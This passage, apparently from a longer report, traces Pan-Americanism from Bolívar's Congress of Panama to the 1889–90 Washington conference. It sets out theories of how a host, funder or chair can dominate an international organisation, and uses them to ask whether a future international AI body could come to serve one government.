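# Pan-Americanism's shift to US-led co-operation, and the risk that an international AI body comes to serve one government

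## What Pan-Americanism was, and what is being asked about AI

Pan-Americanism is the movement for organised co-operation among the states of the Americas. It began in the 1880s, gained formal institutions at a conference in Washington in 1889 and 1890, and eventually led to the Organization of American States (OAS), which still has its headquarters there. The United States called that first conference, provided the seat and paid most of the early running costs. Historians still argue about whether the resulting institutions served all their members or mainly the United States. Governments are now founding international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), and one state may host, fund or chair such a body, as the United States did in the Americas. This report asks whether the body could then come to serve that state's priorities.

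"Pan-Americanism" is a loosely defined term. The paper *Pan Americanism and US Foreign Policy* (2024) uses a broad definition that covers diplomatic, political, economic and cultural projects. The historians Leonard and Karnes, in *Pan-Americanism*, warn that a broad definition "borders on the meaningless" and that any specific one will be partly wrong. They find the movement easier to trace than to define, and it has two separate beginnings.

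### Two projects under one name

Simón Bolívar, the general who led much of Spanish South America to independence, wanted the new republics to form a permanent league with a common defence. The league was meant to protect them if Spain tried to reconquer them, perhaps with help from the Holy Alliance of European monarchies. His invitation of December 1824 went to "the American republics, formerly Spanish colonies", a wording that left out the United States, Brazil and Haiti.

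Bolívar meant to leave the United States out of the league. García Bethancourth (2026), in *Bolivarismo vs panamericanismo*, quotes a letter of May 1825 in which Bolívar called North Americans and Haitians foreigners and wrote that he would never favour inviting them. Francisco de Paula Santander, vice-president of Bolívar's own republic of Gran Colombia, invited the United States anyway, and Bolívar, according to Leonard and Karnes, raised no objection. Adam Ratzlaff writes in a bicentenary article in Diplomatic Courier (2026) that Bolívar himself invited the United States, but the letters contradict this. Bolívar was willing to include a great power, and he invited Britain because he thought the league needed its support, though he also warned a friend that in a proposed alliance with Britain the lion might end up eating the other guests. The Congress of Panama produced a treaty in 1826,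 but only Gran Colombia ratified it, and the league came to nothing.

Sixty-three years later the initiative came from Washington. James G. Blaine, the US Secretary of State, wanted markets for US manufactured goods, and the conference that opened there in 1889 had a customs union and the arbitration of disputes on its agenda. Latin American governments had their own reasons to attend. Cándida Smith (2024) reports in *Pan Americanism* that Venezuela had appealed to Washington for help in 1887, when a German squadron was off its coast, and that governments across the region hoped a united hemisphere would force Europe to change its conduct. The delegates declined the customs union. The conference's lasting result was a commercial information bureau in Washington, which later became the Pan American Union.

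Leonard and Karnes call these the "old" and the "new" Pan-Americanism. Spanish American governments called the four old conferences between 1826 and 1864, usually in response to an outside threat, and sought political and military remedies. By the 1850s they saw the main threat as the United States, which had just taken more than a third of Mexico. The new conferences included nearly every republic, kept to lower-profile subjects such as trade, and followed Washington's lead. The word "Pan-Americanism" dates from the later movement, when the *New York Evening Post* coined it in 1888, so "Bolívar's league" is the safer name for the earlier plan.

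Official accounts differ on whether the inter-American system began with Bolívar's congress of 1826. The OAS, in *Our History*, dates the system from 1889 and Washington's invitation, and mentions only that some scholars go back to 1826. On a page titled *History*, the US diplomatic mission to the OAS gives Washington less credit and traces the organisation to Bolívar's congress.

Scholars also disagree about whether Pan-Americanism grew out of Bolívar's plans. The encyclopedia article *Inter-American System* presents the 1889 conference as building on the failed Spanish American congresses, and Cándida Smith writes that Bolívar's idea "returned" in the 1880s, enlarged to include the United States, Haiti and Brazil. García Bethancourth rejects this connection. He argues that Bolívar meant to unite Spanish America without the United States, while Blaine meant to open the continent's markets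 under US leadership, so the second plan cannot have come from the first. His article ends as a polemic against current US policy, and Bolívar's letters are not enough to prove its conclusion that Pan-Americanism was a plan for domination. The letters do establish the narrower point that Bolívar had not planned what Blaine built.

Tom Long's *Historical Antecedents and Post-World War II Regionalism in the Americas* (2020) describes change in smaller steps during the 1940s, as governments added new arrangements to old ones ("layering") and turned existing institutions to new purposes ("conversion"). Drawing on archives in several countries, Long argues that Latin American leaders judged the inter-American system their best chance of keeping the United States usefully engaged while gaining a voice and restraining it from acting alone. In *Multilateralism in the Americas*, a review of a 2022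 book by Mark Petersen, Sebastián Hurtado-Torres reports that in an earlier period Argentina and Chile initially suspected US motives but later used the institutions for their own ends. According to New Books Network's *The New Pan-Americanism and the Structuring of Inter-American Relations*, historians once studied Pan-Americanism mostly as a framework for US power, but recent work has complicated that picture.

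"Replaced" is the better word for what happened to the institutions. No treaty, staff or seat carried over from 1826 to 1889, only a vocabulary and an aspiration. For AI, the history up to 1890 therefore suggests the risk that when a league of weaker states fails, the strongest neighbour may found its own organisation on terms it has drafted. If Bolívar's league had slowly become a US-led body, the lesson would instead be that one member can capture an organisation of equals from within. That kind of capture is still possible, but the case to examine for it is the Washington-based organisation after 1890.

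### How an international organisation is built

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states create through a treaty or similar instrument under international law, and that has its own legal personality. The UN's International Law Commission includes both requirements in its definition in the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations*. Legal personality lets the organisation hire staff, sign contracts and answer for its own wrongs separately from its members.

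The founding treaty, often called a charter, establishes the organisation's main bodies. An assembly of all the members meets at intervals and takes the main decisions. In the OAS assembly, each state has one vote and the agenda is adopted by a two-thirds majority, according to the OAS's *General Assembly* page. The assembly also approves the budget. A council deals with business between sessions. Some organisations give every member a seat on the council, while others give seats to only a few, which gives members a reason to compete for them.

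The secretariat consists of the permanent staff and its head. The OAS secretariat sends out the notices of meetings and advises the other organs on preparing their agendas, according to the OAS's *General Secretariat* page. Advising on agendas can give officials who have no vote some agenda control, which is the power to decide what a body discusses and in what form a proposal comes to a vote.

Members must pay assessed contributions, which are their shares of the budget. Donors may also make voluntary contributions and earmark them, which means tying them to a purpose the donor chooses.

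A state hosts an organisation when the organisation has its seat on that state's territory. The host issues the visas and has its own ministries nearby, while other members rely on an embassy. When the delegates at Panama agreed to move the league's assembly to Mexico, Bolívar complained in a letter of September 1826, quoted by García Bethancourth, that the move would put it under the immediate influence of a power "already too preponderant", and under that of the United States as well. The host of a founding conference also has power over membership. Leonard and Karnes note that nineteenth-century governments sent delegates to the American conferences because the host had invited them, since there was no rule about who belonged.

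Funders can influence what an international body does without any debate in its assembly. Cándida Smith puts the US share of the Pan American Union's operating costs at about two-thirds. The union's budget was small, though, and most of the money for its hundreds of conferences came from US foundations and from companies with investments in the subject under discussion. These gifts determined how much the union could do. But a state that pays a large assessed share under a fixed scale, and never threatens to withhold it, may gain fairly little influence.

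A chair calls the speakers, rules on procedure and often sums up what the meeting has agreed. This gives the chair real but limited power. Blaine chaired the 1889 conference in his own capital, after his government had taken the delegates on a six-thousand-mile railway tour of American industry, but they still rejected the customs union he wanted.

### Telling dominance from leadership

A state can host, fund and chair an international body without getting its way. Dominance is a lasting pattern in which the body follows one member even when most other members disagree with it. If the others agree with that member, the right word is leadership. Three questions help to tell dominance from leadership.

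1. Do outcomes follow one member where it disagrees with most of the others?
2. Can that member block what the others want?
3. What would it cost the others to leave?

A state's success in getting its way is a sign of dominance only when other members disagree with it. A state that wins every vote may simply share the majority's opinions, or may propose only what the majority already likes. The power to block decisions is a sign of dominance only if it is unequal, because in a body that works by consensus even the smallest member has a veto. How hard it is to leave mostly affects how long dominance can last. Members who can leave easily will go once the organisation stops serving them, so the leading state has to keep them reasonably content. If leaving means losing a market, a loan or military protection, they may stay and tolerate a lot.

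An imaginary organisation of ten states makes safety rules for AI. One of them, Norland, hosts the secretariat and pays half the budget. Norland drafts a rule that developers must report serious accidents within three days. Seven of the other nine members had wanted such a rule for years, and it passes. In this case, Norland has led the organisation. The next year the same seven ask for inspections of large data centres, most of which are in Norland, and Norland is opposed. The head of the secretariat, a Norlander, judges the proposal not yet ready for the agenda that year and in each of the next two. The seven complain but stay, because members get Norland's AI models on good terms and outsiders do not. If other disputes go the same way, Norland dominates the organisation, but the voting record would not show this, because Norland has never voted against the majority.

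The test can miss disagreement, because governments that expect a refusal may stop asking. Influence can also produce agreement. Cándida Smith cites the historian Tulio Halperín Donghi's view that US dominance has relied on "cultural conversion", and adds that private participants in pan-American activities came to assume that US methods worked best. The members' agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether they would have agreed without the conferences, libraries and grants.

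How well the organisation served its smaller members also depends on what they wanted from it. Ratzlaff, in Diplomatic Courier, describes two competing purposes for regional bodies in the Americas, which are to promote co-operation and to restrain the most powerful states for the sake of the rest. A body can promote co-operation well while failing to restrain its strongest members. The dominance test measures only restraint, so a bad result does not mean that the members gained nothing.

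### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers need vast amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run them, mostly in the form of advanced chips. The United States and China are the two leading states, and most of the leading developers are companies under the jurisdiction of one or the other. An international body with a serious task, such as testing the strongest models or checking on large training runs, would therefore depend on Washington or Beijing for access to what it was meant to oversee. The Americas of 1889 were similarly unequal. Cándida Smith finds "no material basis for equality" between the United States and any other member. But AI has two leading states where the Americas had one, so a government that distrusts one may be able to turn to the other. The question is pressing because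 governments are making the founding choices now, including the members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began in Shanghai in July 2026. Such choices can last a very long time, as with the commercial bureau of 1890, which was placed in Washington and whose successor is still there.

No single kind of evidence settles whether a leading state would dominate such a body. Theory can explain how, and under what conditions, a government might steer members who are formally its equals, but not how often this happens. Treaties and internal rules are the best sources on the power to block and the terms of leaving, because founders write these things down there, but they do not show how governments use the rules. Recorded votes come closest to showing who prevails in a disagreement, but they cover only proposals that reached a vote, and the inspections in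 Norland never did.

Statistical studies can detect a tilt towards a powerful state across hundreds of decisions, including ones too small or too private for an assembly. But they cannot easily separate that state's influence from interests it happens to share with the organisation. A good history of a single organisation can do this for one decision at a time, by following it through the correspondence. However, historians tend to choose organisations where something notable happened, so a handful of cases is weak evidence about the average. Researchers can establish who hosts, funds and chairs the existing AI bodies, but these are too young to have had the many disagreements that the test needs. Proposals for future bodies have no track record, and are mainly evidence of which safeguards their designers think a leading state would accept.

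## Theory: how one government can steer an organisation of formally equal members

A government with one vote among many can still steer an international organisation through its position as host, its money, its ties to the staff or its control of the chair. It can also signal that it might leave. Where the charter weights votes, it may have more votes than other members. Political scientists disagree about how much influence a strong state gains in these ways, and about why the other members accept it.

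### The seat

A government that hosts a meeting controls its own border, so it can keep delegates out. The United Nations (UN) and the United States signed a Headquarters Agreement in 1947 to limit that control. The agreement requires the United States to let people invited by the UN travel to the headquarters in New York, however bad their relations with the US government, and to grant their visas promptly.

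In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to take part in the UN General Assembly, where the PLO had observer status. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) sets out the legal dispute. Washington relied on a security proviso that Congress had added when it approved the UN Headquarters Agreement. The UN's Legal Counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, replied that the agreement itself contains no such reservation, and that even Congress's proviso does not cover the headquarters district or the route to it. He added that the State Department had not claimed that Arafat's presence at the UN would in itself threaten US security.

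In a resolution under the same title, the UN General Assembly declared by 151 votes to 2 that the refusal violated the host's obligations. The US government replied that it saw no basis for changing its decision. On 2 December the Assembly voted 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva later that month. Only Israel voted with the United States, and Britain abstained. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Arabs Push for U.N. Move to Geneva* (1988), the State Department had called its refusal "firm and final" but had also said it would not obstruct a move.

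In a similar dispute in August 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and 80 other officials a few weeks before the General Assembly's annual high-level meeting (Lee, 2025, *U.S. revokes visas of Palestinian president, other officials*). Abbas had planned to address the Assembly and attend a meeting on a two-state solution, chaired by France and Saudi Arabia. The State Department said it was holding the Palestinian leadership accountable for breaking commitments and undermining the prospects for peace. It exempted Palestinian diplomats already posted to the UN. The European Union asked Washington to reverse the decision (JURIST, 2025, *EU requests US to reverse visa ban on Palestine officials*). Abbas spoke to the Assembly by video link instead.

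In 1988 the United States, as host, prevailed over nearly every other member on who could enter New York, but it did not control what the Assembly discussed. The members got round the refusal of entry within three weeks because the UN already had an office in Geneva and Washington let them use it. An AI body whose testing equipment stood in one country's data centres could not move so easily. Refusals that nobody contests may matter more than the famous ones. Fleischhauer acknowledged that the United States had turned others away over the years, and that the UN had not insisted when the government concerned chose not to pursue the matter.

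### Money

The imaginary organisation of ten states shows how a funder can lose a vote and still get its way. Suppose the data-centre inspections Norland opposes finally reach a vote. Each member has one vote, and the inspections pass by seven to three. Norland pays $45 million of the $90 million annual budget, and the other nine members pay $5 million each. Norland then announces that it will pay nothing until the members reverse the decision.

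To keep the budget unchanged, the other nine must now pay $10 million each, double their old dues. If the two that voted with Norland refuse to pay more than before, the other seven must pay about $11.4 million each. In general, when a member that pays a share *s* of the budget stops paying, the others must multiply their dues by 1/(1 − *s*). Losing a tenth of the budget raises their dues by 11%. Losing two-thirds, roughly the US share of the Pan American Union's operating costs, would triple them.

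Whether the seven give way depends on how much they value the inspections. If each values them at $3 million a year, it should drop them rather than pay at least $5 million more. If each values them at $8 million, the seven should hold out, though each will be tempted to let the other six pay. Norland may also lose the organisation's accident reports, which it wanted. Its threat works only if it can do without the organisation more easily than the others can do without its money. Suspending the vote of any member in arrears would hardly help, since Norland would lose one vote in ten while the organisation lost half its income.

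The voting record would show a defeat for Norland in either case. Norland could also avoid the quarrel by paying its dues in full and offering an extra $20 million earmarked for accident reporting. The staff would then have good reason to work on accident reports first.

### The staff

A government's telephone call to a senior official may leave no trace, unlike withheld dues, which appear in the accounts. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) uses "informal power" to mean the ability to get results outside normal channels, such as by lobbying an organisation's head or influencing its agenda. Powerful states have better information and immediate access to decision-makers, who are readier to do as they ask. Officials may even favour a strong member unprompted, because they know how much the organisation would suffer if that member lost interest.

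In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore reject the common view that an organisation is a passive mechanism for its member states, and report that they found no detailed case study that supports it. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they argue that a secretariat's staff have authority because people accept decisions that follow impersonal rules, and because the staff have expertise and information that governments lack.

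One use of this authority is to classify. Officials of the UN refugee agency strongly influence who counts as a refugee, which affects the lives of thousands of people. The staff of an AI body would have comparable power if they defined a "serious accident" or set the level of ability at which a model needs special safeguards.

Independent staff have both the ability and a motive to protect the weaker members. Barnett and Finnemore write that UN peacekeeping officials work hard to avoid appearing to be the instrument of any great power, because their influence depends on it. But staff who take no orders from a government may still share its outlook. If most of the people able to test frontier models had trained in one country's laboratories, a secretariat could adopt that country's view of the risks without any pressure from its government. Independent staff can also fail in ways that serve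 nobody, and Barnett and Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004) describes bureaucracies that become obsessed with their own rules.

### The chair and the agenda

A chair can sometimes change a result through the order of votes, without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose nine members must choose a city for a testing centre. Three rank Geneva first, then Nairobi, then Singapore. Three rank Nairobi first, then Singapore, then Geneva. The last three rank Singapore first, then Geneva, then Nairobi. Six of the nine therefore prefer Geneva to Nairobi, six prefer Nairobi to Singapore, and six prefer Singapore to Geneva. Suppose the chair puts two cities to a vote and then sets the winner against the third. If members vote for the city they prefer each time, the city held back for the second round always wins.

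This works only when opinion is divided in such a circle. If one option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins whatever the order of voting, and a chair who dislikes it can only try to keep it off the agenda. No order of voting would have won Blaine his customs union in 1889, because the delegates did not want one.

A government that controls the agenda can have more influence than the formal rules give it if other members defer to its proposals. According to Stone's *Controlling Institutions*, the United States largely controlled the agenda of the G-7, a group of seven rich democracies that worked by consensus. The other members tended to defer to its proposals, although each could formally object to anything. The United States could also threaten to take a subject to a smaller or larger group of countries.

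### Weighted votes

Some charters give up formal equality and weight the votes, usually by money or economic size. A state's share of the votes is then a poor guide to its power. For example, an organisation might have one large member with 40 votes and four small members with 15 each, and require 51 of the 100 votes to pass a proposal. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often each member is decisive by counting its "swings", the winning coalitions that would lose without that member.

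| Winning coalition | Number of such coalitions | Votes | Swings for the large member | Swings for the small members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large member and one small | 4 | 55 | 4 | 4 |
| Large member and two small | 6 | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| Large member and three small | 4 | 85 | 4 | 0 |
| All five members | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Four small members | 1 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | | 14 | 8 |

The large member has 14 of the 22 swings, so 40% of the votes gives it about 64% of the voting power. Each small member has 15% of the votes but only two swings, or about 9% of the voting power. The large member needs only one partner to pass a proposal, while the small members can pass one without it only if all four agree.

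Raising the threshold from 51 to 61 would give the large member a veto, since the four small members have only 60 votes. Yet its Banzhaf share would fall to 11 of 23 swings, about 48%, because it would now need two partners to pass anything. The index combines the power to pass proposals and the power to block them into one number. A government that mainly wanted to block international rules on its own AI companies would prefer the higher threshold, despite the lower score.

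The index also treats every coalition as equally likely and assumes that members decide by voting. Stone notes that many organisations never vote, or nearly always vote unanimously, and that models of majority voting reveal little about them. The main example in Stone's book is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Stone argues that the United States controls the IMF with only 17% of the votes.

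### The threat to leave

Stone attributes this control to what the United States could do outside the IMF. A state has "structural power" when it has an attractive outside option (it could do well by leaving or acting alone) and taking that option would hurt the other members. The state need not carry out the threat or even voice it, and Stone argues that structural power works best when it never has to be used openly.

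The resulting bargain is rarely explicit. In ordinary times the organisation follows its written rules, which give weaker states more say than their size alone would. When the leading state's interests are strongly affected, it takes temporary control through informal channels. The weaker members accept this because the leading state could not credibly promise to obey a rule that badly hurt it, and they would rather have it inside on those terms than outside. They stay only while membership is better overall than leaving, so the leading state cannot interfere all the time.

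The theory predicts that exceptions will be most common where the leading state cares most, and researchers have tested this statistically at the IMF. It also predicts more informal influence where power is very unequal and the leading state's interests are volatile. Stone expects close co-operation to need more transparent and legalistic rules as more members gain the means to manipulate the agenda.

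Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the world* (2000) suggests that the limit on interference is weaker than it looks. Gruber describes "go-it-alone power", which a state or group has when it can proceed with a new arrangement whether or not the others join. Suppose that having no organisation is worth 10 to a small country, joining a new one is worth 8, and staying outside while its neighbours join is worth 5. The country would prefer that nobody founded the organisation, but once the founders go ahead it can only choose between 8 and 5, so it joins voluntarily. Gruber applies this reasoning to the North American Free Trade Agreement and to Europe's monetary union.

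A voluntary signature therefore does not show that a member gained from the organisation. A flexible charter is also weak evidence that the founders were generous. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2005) argues that founders leave terms open to later revision partly to co-opt the losers, who are less likely to attack an arrangement if they can hope to soften it. *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (Rosecrance, 2001), a review of Gruber's book, praises its insight into why states join such bodies but rejects its explanation of why the bodies have multiplied and grown stronger.

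In AI, a leading state could have go-it-alone power because it controls models and chips. It might agree a testing standard with a few partners and sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the standard. Other countries might then join a body they wish did not exist.

### Why a strong state might accept limits

In *After Victory*, John Ikenberry (2000) describes three options for a state that has just won a major war. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or use its temporary advantage to build a lasting order. He argues that a far-sighted winner has reasons to choose the third. The winner accepts some limits on its power and gives up some immediate gains. This eases the other states' fear of being dominated or abandoned, and in return they commit themselves to arrangements that suit the winner and may outlast its lead.

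Ikenberry expects such bargains to be easier when the gap in power is large, because the leader can offer more and the other states have more to fear from it. He also expects democracies to make more credible promises. His main case is the United States after 1945, which he admits tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". The theory therefore predicts that the leading state will accept real limits but keep them as loose as it can.

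John Mearsheimer, a realist, considers such limits unimportant. Realists explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power among states. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) argues that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power, so that institutions "largely mirror the distribution of power". Its example is NATO, "essentially an American tool" for managing power against the Soviet Union. With the Soviet threat gone, realists expected NATO either to disappear or to reconstitute itself around the new balance of power. NATO has survived and grown, but this does little to refute their forecast, which allowed for its survival in a new form.

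Keohane and Martin (1995) replied by asking why major states would invest so much in institutions that had no significance. Mearsheimer had attributed this investment to the ideology of American policymakers, who in his view disliked realism. Ruggie answered that those policymakers had pursued institutional aims in the UN, NATO and European unification while also managing the balance of power. Both replies make it hard to dismiss institutions as insignificant, but an institution can be useful to a government without restraining it. A government might pay generously for an organisation because it does what that government wants.

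Another objection to Ikenberry's argument concerns states that challenge the existing order. In the essay *The Outsiders*, Stacie Goddard argues that membership of international institutions has not restrained states that wanted to overturn that order, including China and Russia, but has helped them find allies and gain leverage over trading partners. Goddard allows that membership can influence the methods such states choose.

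The five theories give different forecasts for Norland's organisation after the inspections pass by seven to three.

| Theory | What is likely to happen next |
|---|---|
| Stone | Norland quietly obtains an exemption for its most sensitive sites, and the rule applies elsewhere. |
| Gruber | Norland starts a rival scheme with a few partners, and the others follow because staying out has become worse. |
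| Ikenberry | Norland accepts inspections if it values the members' lasting commitment more than its secrecy. |
| Mearsheimer | Norland's sites stay closed, whatever the charter requires. |
| Barnett and Finnemore | The staff write the inspection manual, and their definitions decide how much the rule demands of Norland. |

Stone and Ikenberry both think that a leading state may accept limits, but they differ on whether the limits hold when the stakes are high. Stone's bargain compensates weaker members by letting the written rules govern in ordinary times. The disagreement matters a great deal for frontier AI because a government that treats its lead in AI as a matter of national security might see the stakes as high most of the time, and the written rules would then rarely govern.

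### Rules that the strongest state will still accept

If a strong state can leave, rules that bind it tightly may keep it out. In a small model, let *x* be the organisation's independence from its strongest member, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Membership is worth 10 − 8*x* to the strongest member and 2 + 8*x* to each of the others, and staying outside is worth 4 to everyone. The strongest member joins if *x* is at most 0.75, and the others join if *x* is at least 0.25, so they all join at any level of independence from 0.25 to 0.75.

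If the strongest member's outside option improves from 4 to 7, it will accept independence of no more than 0.375. If it can also act alone, as Gruber describes, and reduce the others' outside option from 4 to 2, they will join even at zero independence. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. A better outside option for the strongest state, or a worse one for the rest, permits a less independent organisation. The founders can counter this by making membership more valuable. If the organisation offered the strongest state information worth an extra 2, that state would accept independence of up to 0.625.

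Some historical evidence supports the trade-off. The US Senate rejected the treaty that founded the League of Nations, partly from fear of binding military obligations, and the League began without the United States. Stone adds that Washington sidelined the UN Security Council when it would not back US policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. Too little independence also causes problems. In Stone's account, the IMF came to favour US preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

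Yet strong states sometimes accept rules and votes that go against them. The United States lost a vote over Arafat's visa by 154 to 2 and remained in the UN. It also joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), where panels judge trade disputes by published legal reasoning. Stone considers this much harder to manipulate than a decision left to an executive. That restraint lasted for years, but it depended on continued US consent. Washington later blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which by the end of 2019 had too few members to hear new cases.

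Some rules also burden a strong state more than others. Publishing the reasons for a decision, or recording which governments lobbied the staff, makes interference more embarrassing without forbidding anything. A leading state may accept such rules, and they may restrain it in routine business. A right to inspect that state's own AI laboratories would be a much heavier burden, and the state with the most to inspect might leave a body that insisted on it.

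## Treaties and internal rules: from the Congress of Panama to the Pan American Union, 1826–1945

In 1826, four Spanish American republics meeting at Panama signed rules for a common organisation. The rules gave no member a special position, and they never took effect. In 1890, delegates in Washington agreed on rules that put a small trade office under the US Secretary of State. That office survived, and its other members spent much of the next fifty-five years trying to reduce US control over it.

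### The Congress of Panama

Bolívar prepared for the Congress of Panama through bilateral treaties. Between 1822 and 1825 Gran Colombia signed treaties of confederation with Peru, Chile, Mexico and Central America, in which each side promised to send two delegates to a future assembly. Buenos Aires would sign only a treaty of friendship. In December 1824 Bolívar, then governing Peru, called for the assembly to meet in Panama.

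Santander invited the United States against Bolívar's wishes, but did not offer it membership. The historian Germán de la Reza (2010) explains in *Documentos sobre el Congreso Anfictiónico de Panamá* that Santander wanted neutral powers to attend the talks on trade and international law to deter Spain and its European friends from attempting a reconquest. He reserved the confederation, with its army and navy, for the Spanish Americans, and Colombia's delegates carried separate instructions for the two kinds of talks. Mexico was more open and would have admitted the United States, Brazil and Haiti as members if their delegates had been authorized to join a military alliance.

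Henry Clay, the US Secretary of State, had no such alliance in mind. In almost forty pages of instructions, he told the US delegates to oppose any council with the power to decide disputes between American states, to oppose the independence of Cuba, and to refuse any treaty that let the Spanish American states give one another better trading terms than they gave the United States. De la Reza thinks this came close to sabotage. The instructions made no difference at Panama because neither delegate got there. The US Congress had argued for months about the mission, partly because southern members disliked the new republics' moves against slavery. One delegate then died on the way, and the other did not reach Mexico until January 1827.

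Eight governments announced at some point that they would take part as members, but only four did: Colombia, Peru, Mexico and Central America. Britain sent an observer and the Netherlands a confidential agent. Some of those who stayed away feared that Colombia would dominate. A pamphlet from circles close to the Buenos Aires government argued that Colombia's ability to influence the meeting was enough to cause jealousy, whether or not Colombia used it. After the meeting, a committee of Chile's congress warned that one state "or its leader" might win over most delegates and claim rights over the rest, with the force of the whole confederation behind it. Bernardino Rivadavia, who led Buenos Aires, told the US minister there that the United States ought to direct American policy, since a distant great power looked safer to him than a strong neighbour. Middle-sized states that founded an AI body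 without Washington or Beijing could have the same trouble with their own largest member.

The delegates met from 22 June to 15 July 1826. They drew lots for the presidency, which passed in turn to each of the four delegations. Their main treaty obliged members to defend one another's independence, to make no separate peace, and to consult the others before allying with an outsider. An assembly with two delegates from each state would meet every two years, or every year in wartime. Members had to bring their disputes to it before going to war, but its ruling bound them only if they had agreed to that beforehand. A member that went to war regardless would lose its place, and only a unanimous vote could restore it.

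A second agreement committed the signatories to an army of 60,000 and a budget of more than seven million pesos, figures that de la Reza considers artificial. Peru stayed out of the common navy. The plan for a trade preference failed because Colombia had already promised the United States and Britain terms as good as it gave any other country, so both would also have received any concession it made to its neighbours.

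The congress's seat went to Mexico, which was to supply the largest share of the forces. Yellow fever killed both of the British observer's secretaries around the time of the meeting, and the delegates agreed to move somewhere healthier. Peru suggested Quito, Central America suggested Guatemala, and Colombia preferred to stay in Panama. Mexico first suggested Mérida, then secured Tacubaya, just outside its capital. Bolívar, already disappointed, wrote in August that the congress's power would be a shadow and its decrees mere advice.

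Only Gran Colombia ratified the treaties. One of Peru's delegates, Manuel Vidaurre, went home convinced that Gran Colombia wanted control of his country, helped to overthrow the government that Bolívar had left there, and became foreign minister. In Mexico the president pressed for approval until October 1828. The lower house accepted the main treaty without its clause on outside alliances, but the Senate rejected it. The senators did not want an alliance with states in turmoil, or a treaty about armies that clearly did not exist. By then Central America was in civil war, and Gran Colombia was close to breaking into three countries.

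US diplomats may have hastened the failure. Colombia's delegate, Pedro Gual, suspected the US minister in Mexico, Joel Poinsett, of holding up the votes, and Poinsett did have unusual influence over the strongest faction in the Mexican congress. The US consul in Lima worked with Bolívar's enemies. But even de la Reza, who sympathizes with Bolívar and treats most suspicion of him as prejudice, describes the diplomats as one part of a much wider campaign, in which opponents in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia did much of the damage.

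Spanish American governments tried again at Lima in 1847–48, at Santiago in 1856 and at Lima in 1864–65. None of the alliances they signed came into force. The governments negotiated when they were alarmed, but the alarm had passed by the time they came to ratify. One reason for the first Lima congress was an expedition that a former president of Ecuador was fitting out in Europe, with Spanish help, to retake power, but British authorities had detained its ships about a year before the delegates met. When Blaine sent out his invitations, the Spanish American states had no standing organisation of their own.

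### Drift or replacement

Some evidence supports historians who see Pan-Americanism as a gradual development from Bolívar's league. In 1822, four years before the Congress of Panama, a Colombian envoy said that Colombia would ask the United States to preside over a meeting to align the policies of South and North, according to a US agent in Chile. The envoy was one of those negotiating Bolívar's treaties. Together with Santander's invitation and Mexico's conditional offer of membership, his statement shows that some Spanish Americans could imagine a grouping that included the United States, and even one led by it.

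De la Reza nonetheless rejects the idea that the later system descended from the league. He traces that idea to a history of the Panama congress that the US Government Printing Office published in 1890 as a document of the Washington conference, so this account of the new organisation's origins came partly from its host government. He agrees with the historian Gordon Connell-Smith that the inter-American system came from Monroe's ideas rather than Bolívar's. This seems right for the institutions, since nothing in the rules of the Washington office came from the Panama treaties.

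The Washington organisation's rules favoured the United States most at the beginning.

### Washington, 1889–90

Blaine had first called a conference in 1881, but he left office after President Garfield's assassination and his successor withdrew the invitations. In May 1888 the US Congress passed a law that authorised a new conference and set its agenda, which included a customs union, a common silver coin, uniform customs rules, and a plan for arbitration. Each country had one vote. Blaine presided although he was not a delegate, and Argentina's two delegates stayed away from the opening session in protest.

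A customs union would have abolished duties among the members and set a common tariff on goods from everywhere else. This was a poor bargain for Argentina, because Europe bought most of its exports and supplied most of its capital, while the United States taxed Argentine wool. Roque Sáenz Peña, an Argentine delegate and later the country's president, argued against the union at length, citing trade figures. He ended by answering the slogan "America for the Americans" with a wish that America should be for mankind. The majority of the committee called the customs union impracticable and recommended separate trade treaties instead, which Argentina and Chile also opposed.

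Blaine then used bilateral pressure to get much of what the conference, an assembly of equals, would not give the United States. The US tariff law of October 1890 let the president put duties on sugar, coffee and hides from any country that did not lower its own duties on US goods. Several governments signed agreements under that threat, and in 1892 President Harrison imposed the duties on Colombia, Venezuela and Haiti. The agreements lapsed in 1894, when a new tariff law replaced the 1890 one.

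Like the customs union, compulsory arbitration failed. The US delegation favoured it for most disputes, but Chile, which had taken territory from Peru and Bolivia in a recent war, rejected it. Eleven governments, including the United States, signed an arbitration treaty, but all of them let it lapse.

At the conference of 1889–90, the majority outvoted the host, the United States, on one subject. They recommended that foreigners have the same legal rights as citizens and no more, which would have removed the usual excuse for sending warships to collect a merchant's claim. The recommendation was not binding, and the United States carried on as before. By the first of the three questions in the dominance test, then, the conference did not follow its leading member, though it could not restrain that member either.

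José Martí, the Cuban writer and independence leader, covered the conference for the Buenos Aires newspaper *La Nación*. He told his readers that Spanish America had saved itself from Spain and that the hour of its "second independence" had come. He thought the United States had more goods than it could sell at home and wanted to tie its neighbours to itself and shut out Europe. In 1891 he was Uruguay's delegate on the commission that considered the common silver coin, and he helped defeat the proposal. In his account of the commission, he argued that a nation commands those that sell to it, so a country that wants to stay free must spread its trade among several partners. The delegates were less submissive than Martí expected. But his main worry was economic dependence, which no voting rule could prevent, and the tariff agreements gave that worry some support.

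### The rules of the Washington office

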